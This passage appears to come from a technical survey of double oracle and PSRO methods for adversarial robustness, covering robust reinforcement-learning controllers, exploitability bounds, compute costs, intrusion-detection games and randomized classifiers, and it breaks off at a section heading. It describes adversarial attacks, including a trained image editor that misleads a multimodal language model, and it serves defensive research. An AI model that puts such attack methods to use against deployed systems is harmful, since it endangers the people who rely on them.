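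Some of GRAD's lead over the alternating baselines may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three easier tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the difficulty of the task. Liang and colleagues also did not compare the final mixture with the best single controller in it. In the three-by-three example of double oracle, nearly all of the improvement came from finding one good defense rather than from mixing, and the same could be true here.

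They did test GRAD on some disturbances that it had not met in training. In one test, the coupling limit applied to the average of the last ten perturbations instead of the latest one. The rewards were:

| Task | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | Lead over the better rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
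| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

GRAD has the highest score in every row, though its 5% lead on HalfCheetah could easily disappear with another set of training runs. This attack is also similar to the one used in training. A change to the robot's body is a harder test. When Liang and colleagues restricted the range of HalfCheetah's back joint, GRAD's reward fell from 6,047 to 1,369, while the better of two controllers designed for such changes fell from 5,569 to 1,143. GRAD was 20% ahead, but both had lost more than three-quarters of their reward. Stiffer joints on Hopper and Walker2d reduced reward much less, and GRAD led by 14% and 2%.

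### What a freshly trained attacker measures

Exploitability is how much an opponent could gain by responding to a particular defense. Training a new adversary against each finished controller estimates it much more closely than running a fixed list of attacks, which is the simplest test. A good score on a fixed list shows that the defense withstands those attacks, and a defender who trained on similar ones will get a good score easily. A perturbation that makes one controller fall may be harmless to another with a different gait, so an attack prepared for the first can make the second look safer than it is.

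Like PGD against a classifier, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. If a controller gets a reward of 5,000 with no attack and 3,000 against the strongest adversary anyone has trained, an attacker can reduce its reward by at least 2,000, but a better adversary might reduce it by 4,000.

In double oracle, a missed attack makes the lower bound L look too high, as with a3 in the earlier example. A learned defense that is weaker than the true best response makes the upper bound U look too low. Both errors narrow the apparent gap, so PSRO can appear to have converged when it has only stopped finding improvements. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a pair of strategies that nobody has improved on with the available computing power.

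Researchers can check how loose the bound is in games small enough to solve exactly. *Approximate exploitability* does this for opponents that combine a learned network with a search through possible moves. In Leduc poker, these opponents found 86% of the true exploitability of a player who acts at random and 93% of a trained agent's. In liar's dice, the figures were 94% and 97%.

The method did worse in a version of Texas hold'em against a player who always calls, matching every bet and never raising or folding. It found 69% of the possible gain, while a simple search with hand-written poker rules found 99%. Against a random player, the learned opponent found 99% and the search found 65%. Because each method missed gains that the other found, an evaluator who runs several kinds of attacker and keeps the worst result will get a tighter bound than one who relies on a single kind.

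GRAD's test lacks that variety for sensor attacks, since Liang and colleagues used PA-AD both to train the controllers and to produce the reported attacks. They chose it because it was the strongest state attack they tried. If PA-AD tends to miss a certain kind of attack, the controllers will not have trained against it and the test will not reveal the gap. A mixture may also be harder to learn to attack than a single controller, because the adversary faces different controllers from one episode to the next. Part of GRAD's lead could therefore come from weaker attackers rather than a stronger defense.

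More attackers can reduce this risk. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested their methods against a large and varied population of adaptive attackers. If the evaluator keeps the most damaging attacker, each added attacker can tighten the bound but not loosen it. Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, derives bounds with separate terms for sampling error and for the error of an imperfect best response. More episodes reliably shrink the sampling error, but the best-response error is harder to measure because doing so requires the true best response.

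### A convergence proof for a different kind of game

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if episodes have a finite length and there is a fixed number of discrete actions. Suppose that every trained response comes within η/4 of the best possible one, where η is the exploitability that the user is willing to accept. If the two trained responses together gain less than η/2, then the two true best responses together gain less than

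η/2 + η/4 + η/4 = η,

so the current mixtures are close enough to equilibrium. If the trained responses gain more than that, at least one of them must be a new policy. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so this cannot go on forever.

The robots do not meet these conditions. Their episodes end, but joint forces, sensor readings and perturbations can each take any value within a range, so the set of policies is infinite and the counting argument does not apply. Making only the actions discrete would not fix this, because a policy must still choose an action for each of infinitely many possible readings. The 2020 theorem on continuous games allows infinite sets of strategies but requires exact best responses, and PPO does not guarantee even responses within η/4 of the best.

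Even where the proposition applies, it provides little information about running time. If a policy chooses one of three actions in each of 20 situations, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible policies, and in the worst case the algorithm would have to add all of them. The evidence that GRAD works on robots is therefore entirely experimental.

### The cost of training and the step to camera images

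Training on one V100, a data-center graphics processor introduced in 2017, took about 20 hours for each of the three easier tasks and 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid. That is practical for a laboratory, but the networks are tiny and the inputs are short lists of numbers. Even so, Liang and colleagues did their initial parameter tuning on a much simpler task, balancing a pendulum, to save time. They list the number of rounds as a limitation and leave image inputs to future work.

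PSRO can handle inputs that resemble images. The laser-tag agents of 2017 received grids of 21 × 20 colored cells, or 1,260 numbers. But no adversary altered those grids, and a camera image has far more values. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) judge in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that GRAD and similar methods require a lot of computation and do not scale to images.

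They also found that a cap on pixel changes can be the wrong limit for a camera. In a driving simulator, PGD with changes of up to 15 out of 255 added visible noise but left the pedestrians at a crosswalk in place. Their attack uses an image-generating model to remove the pedestrians from the picture while keeping each frame consistent with the ones before it. It cut rewards by more than half in various environments and broke every defense they tested. A controller trained to equilibrium against capped pixel changes would have no guarantee against this attack, because the game used to compute that equilibrium doesn't include it.

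No published work yet seems to train full PSRO populations for controllers that receive attacked camera images. Recent applications address other problems. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) pits attack policies against detection policies, and *COvolve* (2026) pits control policies written by a language model against generated environments.

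The most closely related method that uses real photographs is for models that answer questions about images. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor to mislead such a model, then trained the model on the edited images, and repeated this for three rounds. The editor earned the full reward only if the model answered incorrectly twice in a row and the objects in the question remained sufficiently intact. The editor began with examples of added objects and learned by itself to remove and replace objects too. This is alternating training, with no payoff table or mixture, because each side trained only against the other's latest version.

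Accuracy on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, rose from 71.0% to 80.3%. A control model trained on unedited images reached 74.8%, so the attacks account for about 5.5 points of the gain. On HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, accuracy started at 64.1% and rose to 71.8% for the control and 72.4% for the adversarially trained model, so almost all of that gain came from the extra training. Both tests use ordinary images, and Bao and colleagues did not train a new editor against the finished model, so its exploitability remains unknown.

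## Games built to defeat double oracle, and the cost of each round (2024–2026)

The total computation double oracle needs depends on the number of rounds and how much computation each one takes. About 15 rounds were enough on the laser-tag map with 32 sensor placements, and tens or hundreds usually produce strong strategies even in games far too large to list. But in general, the algorithm is only guaranteed to stop before it runs out of strategies. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct games that force it to work through a large share of all the strategies. With neural networks, even 20 rounds can take a lot of computation.

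### A game in which each response gains one step

Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. If the numbers are equal, neither scores. Otherwise the player with the higher number wins one point from the other, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. With four numbers, the row player's scores are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
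| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The highest number never loses, so both players pick it at equilibrium. Suppose double oracle starts with both players at 0. The best response is 1, which wins two points, while any higher number wins only one. Both players add 1 to their sets and play it in the new restricted game. The best response to that is 2, and each later round likewise adds only the next number. Each player could gain two points by switching, so exploitability is 4 in every round until the last, when it drops to zero.

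The top number beats every other number, including the current strategy. But it wins by one point instead of two, so the oracle doesn't return it until the players have reached the number just below it. A best response maximizes the gain against the current mixture, and in this game that gives the players no information about the numbers further up.

Double oracle takes about as many rounds as this game has strategies. That number is exponential in the size of the game's description because the game can be written compactly. Each player gives a number as k binary digits, most significant first, without seeing the other's digits. Scoring requires tracking only whether the players are level, whether one may be ahead by exactly one, or whether one is ahead by more. When the lead is exactly one, as with 1000 against 0111, the leader has only 0s after the first difference and the other player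 has only 1s. The number of states therefore grows in proportion to k, while the number of strategies doubles with each digit.

With 20 binary digits, there are about a million numbers. If both starting numbers are chosen at random, there is a one-in-four chance that both fall in the lower half, and double oracle then needs at least about 524,000 rounds.

This is a partially observable stochastic game, in which the players' moves change a state that they cannot fully see. The result does not depend on how the algorithm breaks ties, because every restricted game has one equilibrium and every mixture has one best response. It also holds even though each player's equilibrium strategy is a single number. A short list of strategies is sufficient, but double oracle still takes exponentially long to find it.

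A better starting point would help in this game. *CAP-DO* (2026) uses a learned model to propose starting strategies for a family of related games. But the worst-case bound barely changes, because it still counts every strategy outside the starting sets. With 1,000 strategies per player and ten proposed for each, the bound is 1,980 added strategies.

### A game that depends on unlucky ties

Without the two-point bonus, every higher number is an equally good response. Double oracle then takes exponentially many rounds only if the oracle always picks the next number up. An oracle that picked randomly among the higher numbers would reach the highest of a million numbers in fewer than 20 rounds on average.

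The result for extensive-form games, which are written as a tree of possible moves, depends on ties in the same way. In Zhang and Sandholm's example, chance picks one of k positions, and each player chooses 0 or 1 there. In position 1, the second player wins if the choices differ. In any other position, the second player wins only by choosing 1 when the first player chooses 0. The first player should therefore flip a coin in position 1 and always choose 1 elsewhere.

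A strategy must name a choice for every position. Suppose the second player's current strategy is 0 in position 1 and an arbitrary string of choices elsewhere. The first player can win everywhere by choosing 0 in position 1 and 1 in all the others, and that reply also works against any other string. Copying the second player's choices exactly is an equally good response to this strategy, but it fails once the string changes. If the first player's oracle keeps returning copies, and the second player's oracle keeps returning new strings that gain nothing, the algorithm runs for at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds.

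This requires the worst choice of starting strategies, restricted equilibria and best responses. The example also no longer works if the algorithm adds a strategy only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount. That rule does not help in the number game, because every new response there gains two points. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether the minimum-gain rule guarantees a polynomial number of rounds in tree-form games. Versions of double oracle that expand the game tree instead of a list of complete strategies do have such a guarantee.

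### What the examples imply for image classifiers

Neither result shows that double oracle is slow for one-shot image classification, where the defender draws a model, the attacker picks a perturbation, and the game ends. The number game can also be written as a one-shot table, but its payoffs were chosen to make progress slow. Double oracle would be similarly slow for classifiers only if there were a long series of attacks or defenses, each the best response to the current mixture but a poor guide to what comes later. The proofs don't establish whether such a series exists.

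Accepting an approximate equilibrium can also greatly reduce the number of strategies needed. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player picks a string of k binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium requires all 2ᵏ strings, but a good approximation requires few. After about 40 rounds, each player has 20 strings and the guess is right 5% of the time. Switching to an unused string would improve the first player's chance of winning by only five percentage points. This is encouraging for classifiers, where nobody expects an exact equilibrium. The number game is worse because its exploitability doesn't shrink as the rounds proceed.

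All these results count rounds and assume exact best responses. For neural networks, finding even an approximate response is the expensive part.

### The cost of a round with neural networks

Suppose a mixed defense contains 10 networks, and the attacker needs a perturbation for each of 10,000 test images. To lower the mixture's average accuracy, the attacker needs a gradient from all 10 networks at each PGD step. With 100 steps per image, the attack takes 10 million gradient computations, each a forward and backward pass through one network.

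The defender then trains a new network against the current mixture of attacks, which requires attacked training images too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of these. For a population of ten defenses and ten attacks, the costs of one round are roughly:

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the test images | 10 networks × 10,000 images × 100 steps | 10 million gradients |
| Attack the training images | 10 networks × 50,000 images × 100 steps | 50 million gradients |
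| Train the new defense | 50,000 images × 100 passes | 5 million gradients |
| Fill 21 new table entries | 21 × 10,000 images | 210,000 classifications |

Training takes only 5 million gradients here because the stored attacks are fixed, so the defender can alter the images once and reuse them. If the defender instead ran seven PGD steps against the new network at every pass, as Mądry and colleagues did, training would take 40 million gradients. Storing the altered images for one attack takes about 150 MB for the CIFAR-10 training set and about 190 GB for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 × 224 pixels.

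The attacks also take more computation as the mixture grows. If each round adds one network and none drops out, the attacks in the first 20 rounds take about 1.3 billion gradients, and those in the first 40 take 4.9 billion. Using 10 PGD steps instead of 100 would cut this by 90%, but the attacker would be more likely to miss an attack, as with a3 in the three-by-three example.

Bighashdel and colleagues identify training the responses and simulating the payoffs as two compute-intensive parts of PSRO. In the image example, the payoff table takes little compute because each entry needs only one classification per image. Training the responses takes nearly all of it. Existing ways to make training more efficient include starting a new policy from an old one's weights, training several policies in parallel, and storing the whole population in one shared network.

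Other methods try to make each round more productive by changing which strategies the algorithm adds, how it chooses its settings, or what serves as the oracle. The three methods below were tested on card, dice, matrix and similar games, but not on perception tasks. Bighashdel and colleagues list uses of PSRO and double oracle in computer vision, including data augmentation for object detection and video tracking, but don't report how much computation they require.

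### Choosing which strategies to add

The "strategy exploration problem" is to find the smallest set of strategies that represents the full game well. One measure of a set's quality is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability in the full game that any mixture of the strategies found so far can achieve. It does not depend on how the algorithm mixes the strategies.

In the three-by-three example, the weaker response would have been the better defense to add. Double oracle added d2 in round 2 because it scores 0.55 against a2, while d3 scores only 0.40. Adding d3 instead would have given the defender a guarantee of 0.40 rather than 0.34.

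Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the problem affects every rule that chooses its mixture from the restricted payoff table alone. For any such rule and any N, they construct a game with N strategies in which the algorithm either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. At each step they run the rule, observe its mixture, and add a strategy that is the best response to that mixture but not to any earlier mixture. Each new strategy also beats all the earlier ones, so the last strategy beats all the others and is the equilibrium. In some of these games, a rule with access to all the payoffs would reach the equilibrium in three rounds.

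Their method, Global PSRO, looks beyond the table by testing candidates before choosing one. Each round has two stages:

1. Train responses to 16 different mixtures of the current strategies. One is the usual equilibrium and the other 15 are random. A single network takes the mixture as an input, so one training run produces all 16 responses.
2. Estimate the population exploitability that would result from adding each response. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent trained to exploit the resulting population.

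The main test was Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. With 13 cards and 153.6 million simulated steps, enough for at most 64 training runs, Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046. Standard PSRO reached 0.193, anytime PSRO 0.191, and the strongest competitor, which also shares one network among its policies, 0.132. Global PSRO reached 0.160 after 38.4 million steps, which was better than standard PSRO did with four times as many steps. It also did better in Leduc poker, liar's dice and five-card Goofspiel, but not in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards and where standard PSRO was about as good or slightly better.

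When Zhang and colleagues picked one of the 16 candidates at random, much of the advantage disappeared, so the selection step contributes to it. The Goofspiel figures are imprecise. Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between two checkpoints, although adding strategies cannot raise the true value. Errors of about 0.03 are therefore likely, but Global PSRO's lead over the strongest competitor is nearly three times that.

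In the classifier game, the random mixtures would also have to lead to useful candidates. Defense d3 is not the best response to any mixture of a1 and a2, so this method could not have proposed it in round 2. d3 becomes a candidate only after the attacker finds a3.

### Choosing the settings automatically

PSRO also needs a rule for mixing old strategies, starting weights for each new policy, and a limit on each policy's training time. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a Transformer on records of earlier runs to choose these settings in every round. The objective was to keep both exploitability and training time low, each measured relative to the first round.

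The mixing rule was a weighted combination of three existing ones: equal probabilities, an approximate equilibrium, and α-Rank, which ranks strategies by how well they would survive in an evolving population. The combination ended with lower exploitability than any of the three rules alone in the matrix games, which had random payoffs and between 100 and 300 strategies per player. This held at all five game sizes, although the Transformer had learned from 200 × 200 games.

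The results were weaker in games that require trained policies. After training on Leduc poker, the Transformer beat the standard methods in a negotiation game and tic-tac-toe, but not in Leduc poker itself, Goofspiel or liar's dice. In the run for which Li and colleagues show the weights, it also gave each mixing rule a weight of around one-third throughout. A fixed equal combination might have done about as well, but they did not include one in their comparison.

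After about ten rounds, their other tuning method, a standard program called Optuna, cut the training of new policies to very little. Exploitability stopped falling while it was still high, and ten more rounds did not help. In the classifier game, cutting PGD steps to save time could cause the same problem, and it would be harder to notice.

### Programs written by a language model

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each new policy as a program. The model receives the game's rules and either the source code or a description of the opponents in the current mixture. In one version, it revises a losing program up to ten times. In another, AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, generates many variants and keeps improving the ones that score well. Each run lasted 20 rounds.

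The method was tested in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs, mostly from past competitions, and in Leduc poker matches of 100 hands against three fixed opponents. The baseline was PSRO with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Leduc poker: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
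| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The programs did much better than the neural policies on every measure. In poker, the evolved programs won more than a player that used a near-equilibrium strategy, but they were slightly easier to beat. That player averaged 39.8 and did not lose on average to any of the three opponents. Information about the opponents was essential for limiting losses. When the model wrote rock-paper-scissors programs in one attempt without it, the average was still 135.3, but the worst loss rose to 614.2.

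These losses do not measure exploitability, because the opponents were fixed rather than trained against the finished mixture. The language model's training data also probably included discussions of rock-paper-scissors strategies, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge, and that knowledge would be less useful in an unfamiliar game. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and a newer one might write better responses.

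Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle observations with very many values, and a camera image has thousands or millions. Replacing an image classifier with a readable set of rules would be especially hard. A code-writing oracle is better suited to producing attacks, since PGD is already a short program.

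## Detecting intruders: an exact solution and neural best responses (2019–2025)

Double oracle can stop at a wrong answer when its oracles are approximate, and in most games nobody can detect the error because the right answer is unknown. In *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions*, Šilhavý (2019) got around this by designing detection games with an exact solution and running double oracle on them. The work is a master's thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Most of its results seem to come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little, but some of the errors are large and have clear causes.

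### A game with a limit on false alarms

The attacker chooses a point, such as the amount of data to steal over one connection. Each point is worth between 0 and 10 to the attacker, who receives that amount if the defender's classifier lets the point through and nothing if it flags the point. To keep the defender from flagging everything, the game includes a sample of benign points, and the defender's mixture may flag at most 1% of them on average.

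Šilhavý calls the game "almost zero-sum" because this limit applies only to the defender. A fine for each false alarm would have cost the defender something without benefiting the attacker, and games of that kind are much harder to solve. The limit only adds a line to the usual linear program. The defender looks for probabilities p(d) and the smallest v such that

Σ over d of p(d) · g(d, a) ≤ v for every attack a, and

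Σ over d of p(d) · f(d) ≤ 0.01,

where g(d, a) is the attacker's gain and f(d) is the share of benign points that classifier d flags. A classifier that flags 20% of them is therefore allowed, as long as the defender uses it no more than 5% of the time and the others raise no false alarms.

Flagging a point outside the benign sample causes no false alarms, so the best defense always flags it. Only an attack that exactly copies a benign point can succeed, and the defender has to decide how to distribute a few false alarms among those points. The simplest game has ten benign points, so their flagging probabilities can add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The defender assigns all of this to the point with the highest value, 1.5512, and flags it 10% of the time. The value of the game is therefore 1.5512 × 0.9 = 1.396. For larger samples, a linear program with one variable per benign point finds the exact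 value in about a second or less.

This defense is impractical because it would flag any legitimate connection that differed slightly from the sample. Its value is still a valid benchmark, since no classifier can limit the attacker to less. A classifier that must also accept new benign points will usually allow the attacker more.

### How close double oracle came

In Šilhavý's double oracle, the linear program above solves the restricted game. The attacker's oracle tries a grid of 100 values per dimension, then improves the best ones by following the gradient. The defender's oracle trains an ordinary classifier to separate the benign points from the attacks in the current mixture. The run stops when neither oracle finds an improvement of more than 0.05.

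Šilhavý tried decision trees, support vector machines (SVMs) with polynomial boundaries, and neural networks with one hidden layer of up to 20 neurons. The table gives the attacker's gain for the best setting of each, so lower is better for the defender.

| Attacker's utility | Dimensions | Exact value | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 1 | 1.396 | 1.396 | 1.396 | 1.503 |
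| Steady rise | 2 | 2.003 | 2.003 | 2.003 | 2.376 |
| Steady rise | 3 | 1.842 | 1.842 | 1.842 | 3.536 |
| One peak | 1 | 7.119 | 7.119 | 7.119 | 7.644 |
| One peak | 2 | 6.224 | 6.224 | 6.318 | 6.835 |
| One peak | 3 | 5.958 | 6.111 | – | 9.741 |
| Two peaks | 1 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.791 | 1.765 |
| Two peaks | 2 | 0.921 | 1.191 | 0.921 | 4.598 |
| Two peaks | 3 | 0.871 | 8.692 | 0.868 | 8.610 |

The SVMs came within the tolerance of 0.05 in seven of their eight games. The table leaves out an SVM result of 0.751 for the last game because it is too far below the exact value to be correct. The trees did well except when the benign points lay along a diagonal, which takes many horizontal and vertical cuts to separate. The neural networks missed the exact value in all nine games.

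Too few neurons cannot fully explain the networks' results, because training also failed to find a good classifier that a network with one hidden neuron could represent. In the first game a single cut is enough, and a tree with one cut reached 1.396. A network with one hidden neuron can also make a single cut, but it finished at 9.899, and 20 neurons only brought this down to 1.503.

The stopping test did not detect the problem. In the three-dimensional game with a steady rise, the best network run stopped because further training produced nothing better, with the attacker still gaining 3.536. The defender could have held the attacker to 1.842, so exploitability was at least 1.69 when the algorithm stopped. These networks were tiny, and modern training would probably do better on such small problems.

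One of the decision tree's errors has a different cause. The tree learned its training task correctly, but that task differed slightly from the defender's problem in the game. In the one-dimensional game with two peaks, the best defense flags the most valuable of five benign points 5% of the time, which gives 0.832 × 0.95 = 0.791. The training procedure counted a mistake on a benign point as 1 and a missed attack at that point as only 0.832, so it never produced a tree that flagged the point. Reducing the weight of each benign point to one-fifth lowered the result to 0.792.

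### A missed attack and a bad shortcut

In an early version of the first game, double oracle stopped at 1.052, 25% below the lowest value any defense can achieve. The decision tree had left a gap about 0.00001 wide around the most valuable benign point, and the attacker's search missed it. Šilhavý fixed this by adding every benign point to the list of attacks the oracle checks. The result rose to the correct 1.396, and the run took 41 rounds instead of 169.

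Having the players alternate caused a larger error. On the two-dimensional game with two peaks, SVMs reached the exact value of 0.921 after 104 rounds when both players responded to each other's mixtures in every round. When the players alternated and the defender trained only against the newest attack, the run stopped after eight rounds at a value of 5.0. Alternating was almost a third faster in an easier game, so a quick test may not reveal the problem.

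The resulting defenses were also large, typically mixing tens or hundreds of classifiers. The attacker usually mixed fewer than ten points, and used just one in almost half of the experiments. Šilhavý found that many of these classifiers were no better than others in the set and suggests removing them. Hundreds of large image networks would take up a lot of storage.

### Choosing which alerts to investigate

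Intrusion detection systems produce far more alerts than analysts can check. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, model the choice of which alerts to investigate as a zero-sum game divided into half-hour periods. The attacker launches attacks within a budget, each attack sets off certain types of alert, and the defender investigates a limited number of alerts. The defender detects an attack by investigating any one of its alerts, and otherwise suffers a loss that depends on the attack's severity.

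In the paper's data, a web attack sets off six alerts of a type that ordinary traffic sets off about 1,600 times per period. A defender who investigates 500 alerts of this type at random misses all six about 11% of the time, and one who spends the whole budget on other types always misses the attack. The attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy and sees all the alerts, but does not see which pure strategy the defender has currently drawn.

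A pure strategy in this game is a policy that specifies what to do for any set of outstanding alerts. The linear program is the usual one, with stored policies in place of classifiers and attacks. Each entry in the payoff table is the negative of the defender's expected total loss, with later losses counting slightly less.

As in PSRO, both sides' best responses are neural policies trained by reinforcement learning. The defender's network outputs a share of the budget for each alert type, which avoids listing every combination of alerts. The attacker's network outputs a probability for each attack, scaled so that the expected cost fits the budget. Each network has a single hidden layer of 16 or 32 units. Most runs took fewer than ten rounds.

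The intrusion data came from CICIDS2017, a recording of traffic from ten ordinary desktops and five attacking laptops. Tong and colleagues ran it through Suricata, an open-source detection system, which left seven attacks and seven alert types. Their policy did 50% better than spreading the budget evenly. Following Suricata's own priorities did worse than the even split, because the top-priority types alone produced about 48,000 false alerts per period and the defender could investigate only about 1,000. Four of the seven attacks set off only lower-priority alerts, so they always succeeded under that policy.

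The second test used 284,807 card transactions, fewer than 0.2% of them fraudulent, and covered three types of fraud and three types of alert. Here the baselines included GAIN and RIO, two earlier game-theoretic methods that plan for one period at a time. The new policy typically did at least 25% better than all the baselines, and GAIN and RIO sometimes did worse than an even split.

Tong and colleagues also tested the policy against different attackers. A wrong estimate of the attacker's budget increased intrusion losses by about 5% and fraud losses by less than 10%. They then replaced the trained attacker with one that split its budget evenly and one that greedily chose the most damaging attacks. The policy still beat the baselines on the intrusion data, but on the fraud data RIO did 8% to 13% better than the policy against the greedy attacker. This is the usual drawback of an equilibrium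 strategy, which limits the worst loss but does not exploit a predictable opponent. But with a large defense budget, a better attacker could raise RIO's losses by nearly 18%.

These attackers chose differently among the same seven attacks or three types of fraud, and none used a novel attack. Tong and colleagues had removed an eighth attack type in the original traffic data, distributed denial of service, because it set off no alerts and no choice of alerts could have caught it. They also had no exact value to check against, and, as with GRAD, the strongest attacker in their tests came from the same learning method that had trained the defense.

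### When an action is a set of devices

Splitting a budget into shares does not help when a player has to choose a set of devices to attack or repair. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) built a network simulator with this problem in *CyGym* and used it to model Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against US infrastructure. The attacker probes and compromises devices, while the defender can scan, clean, upgrade or disconnect them. Ten devices allow 1,024 sets, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰, before counting the possible actions on each set.

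They argue that a standard reinforcement learning method called DDPG is a poor oracle for such a game. DDPG trains an "actor" network to choose actions and a "critic" network to estimate how good an action is. The actor outputs continuous numbers, and the algorithm rounds each part of the action separately, so parts that look good alone may combine badly. Their replacement, DOAR ("double oracle with actor response ascent"), lets the critic guide the choice:

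1. For each device, list every action on that device alone, as well as doing nothing.
2. Score these actions with the critic, keep the best five, and draw one at random, favoring higher scores.
3. Merge the draws for all devices into one joint action.

The number of actions to score now grows in proportion to the number of devices. But because DOAR scores each device alone, it can miss an attack on two devices that is valuable only if both are compromised. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge this but note that double oracle can still make progress with a response that improves on the current mixture, even if it isn't the best one.

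The evidence that DOAR finds better responses is thin. The direct comparison with DDPG uses an artificial two-dimensional surface, on which DDPG got stuck in a poor region and DOAR's search found a better one. The simulator tests, with ten devices, compared DOAR with simple policies instead. Against the DOAR defender, the DOAR attacker scored 1,328, a random attacker 1,085 and an attacker who did nothing 971. Doing nothing scores so well because many devices are already compromised at the start. Against a defender with a fixed schedule of scans and resets, however, the random attacker scored 1,044 and the DOAR attacker only 840. Beating a few simple policies also does not show that the DOAR attacker and defender are close to equilibrium.

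In a later, less favorable comparison, *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) tested DOAR and IPPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, as oracles in the same double oracle loop. IPPO had the higher average utility per device on networks of 10 and 50 devices, and DOAR had the higher average at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each setting had only two runs, and at ten devices the error bars were nearly as large as DOAR's score. A high average utility for the two players also does not show that either is hard to exploit.

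Nobody can compute CyGym's true equilibrium, so in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) measured exploitability there only within a fixed pool of policies. This measure misses any better policy outside the pool. They tested their method for saving simulations on smaller games whose equilibrium can be computed. The method simulates the payoff table entries that matter most to the equilibrium and predicts the rest. With a third of the simulations, it did about as well as a full table in a game whose equilibrium mixes two strategies per side. In a game whose equilibrium mixes twelve, its exploitability was 8.2% of the payoff range, compared with 4.5% for the full table.

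### From three dimensions to 3,072

The attack spaces in these games are far smaller than those for images. Šilhavý's grid was impractical beyond three dimensions, since five would have needed about 200 GB of memory, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Tong and colleagues' attacker chooses among seven attacks at most. The close matches between SVMs and the exact values therefore provide little evidence about image classifiers. The exact solution does not apply to image classifiers either, because it depends on the defender flagging everything outside a known sample, whereas an image classifier must give every image a label.

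The limit on false alarms corresponds directly to a minimum clean accuracy, which a defender can add to the linear program as one more constraint. Suppose the minimum is 92%. If one model scores 94% on clean images and a more robust one scores 80%, the mixture can use the robust model at most one-seventh of the time.

Šilhavý's repair to the attacker's oracle is also easy to apply to images. An attacker can start PGD from perturbations that worked against earlier defenses, as well as from random ones, and keep the most damaging result. DOAR's weakness matters less for ordinary PGD, which adjusts all the pixels together, than it would for an attacker who may change only a few pixels and has to choose which ones, because two changes that are harmless alone may fool the classifier together.

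## Classifiers chosen at random: equilibrium theorems and first algorithms (2020–2023)

Mixing four image networks takes at least four times as much training and storage as using one, so a mixed defense is worthwhile only if it does something a single good network cannot. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers proved what mixing can achieve against adversarial examples and trained the first mixtures of image networks based on this theory, but only small gains remained under stronger attacks.

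### Why no single classifier is in equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, study a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, while an attacker can move each input by at most ε. They assume that any input can belong to either class, so no classifier is perfect. The attacker gains 1 for each error and loses a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input it moves. In a variant, the penalty depends on how far the input moves. Under these assumptions, no classifier and attack are best responses to each other.

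The proof uses a narrow strip on the +1 side of the classifier's boundary, where every input is close enough for the attacker to move it across. The attacker moves all the class +1 inputs in this strip over the boundary. It leaves the class −1 inputs in place because the classifier already gets them wrong and moving them would incur a penalty. The strip now contains only class −1 inputs, so the defender would do better to label it −1. The original classifier is therefore not a best response to the best attack on it, and the same argument applies to every other classifier.

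Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. For example, if the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every input as far as possible toward the boundary without changing which boundary is best for the defender.

Pinot and colleagues prove that a defender who knew the attack would always want to change the classifier. This is narrower than their conclusion that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. A company that has to release its model first can't change it in response to the attack, and one particular classifier may still be the best to commit to.

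### Adding a reply to the best attack

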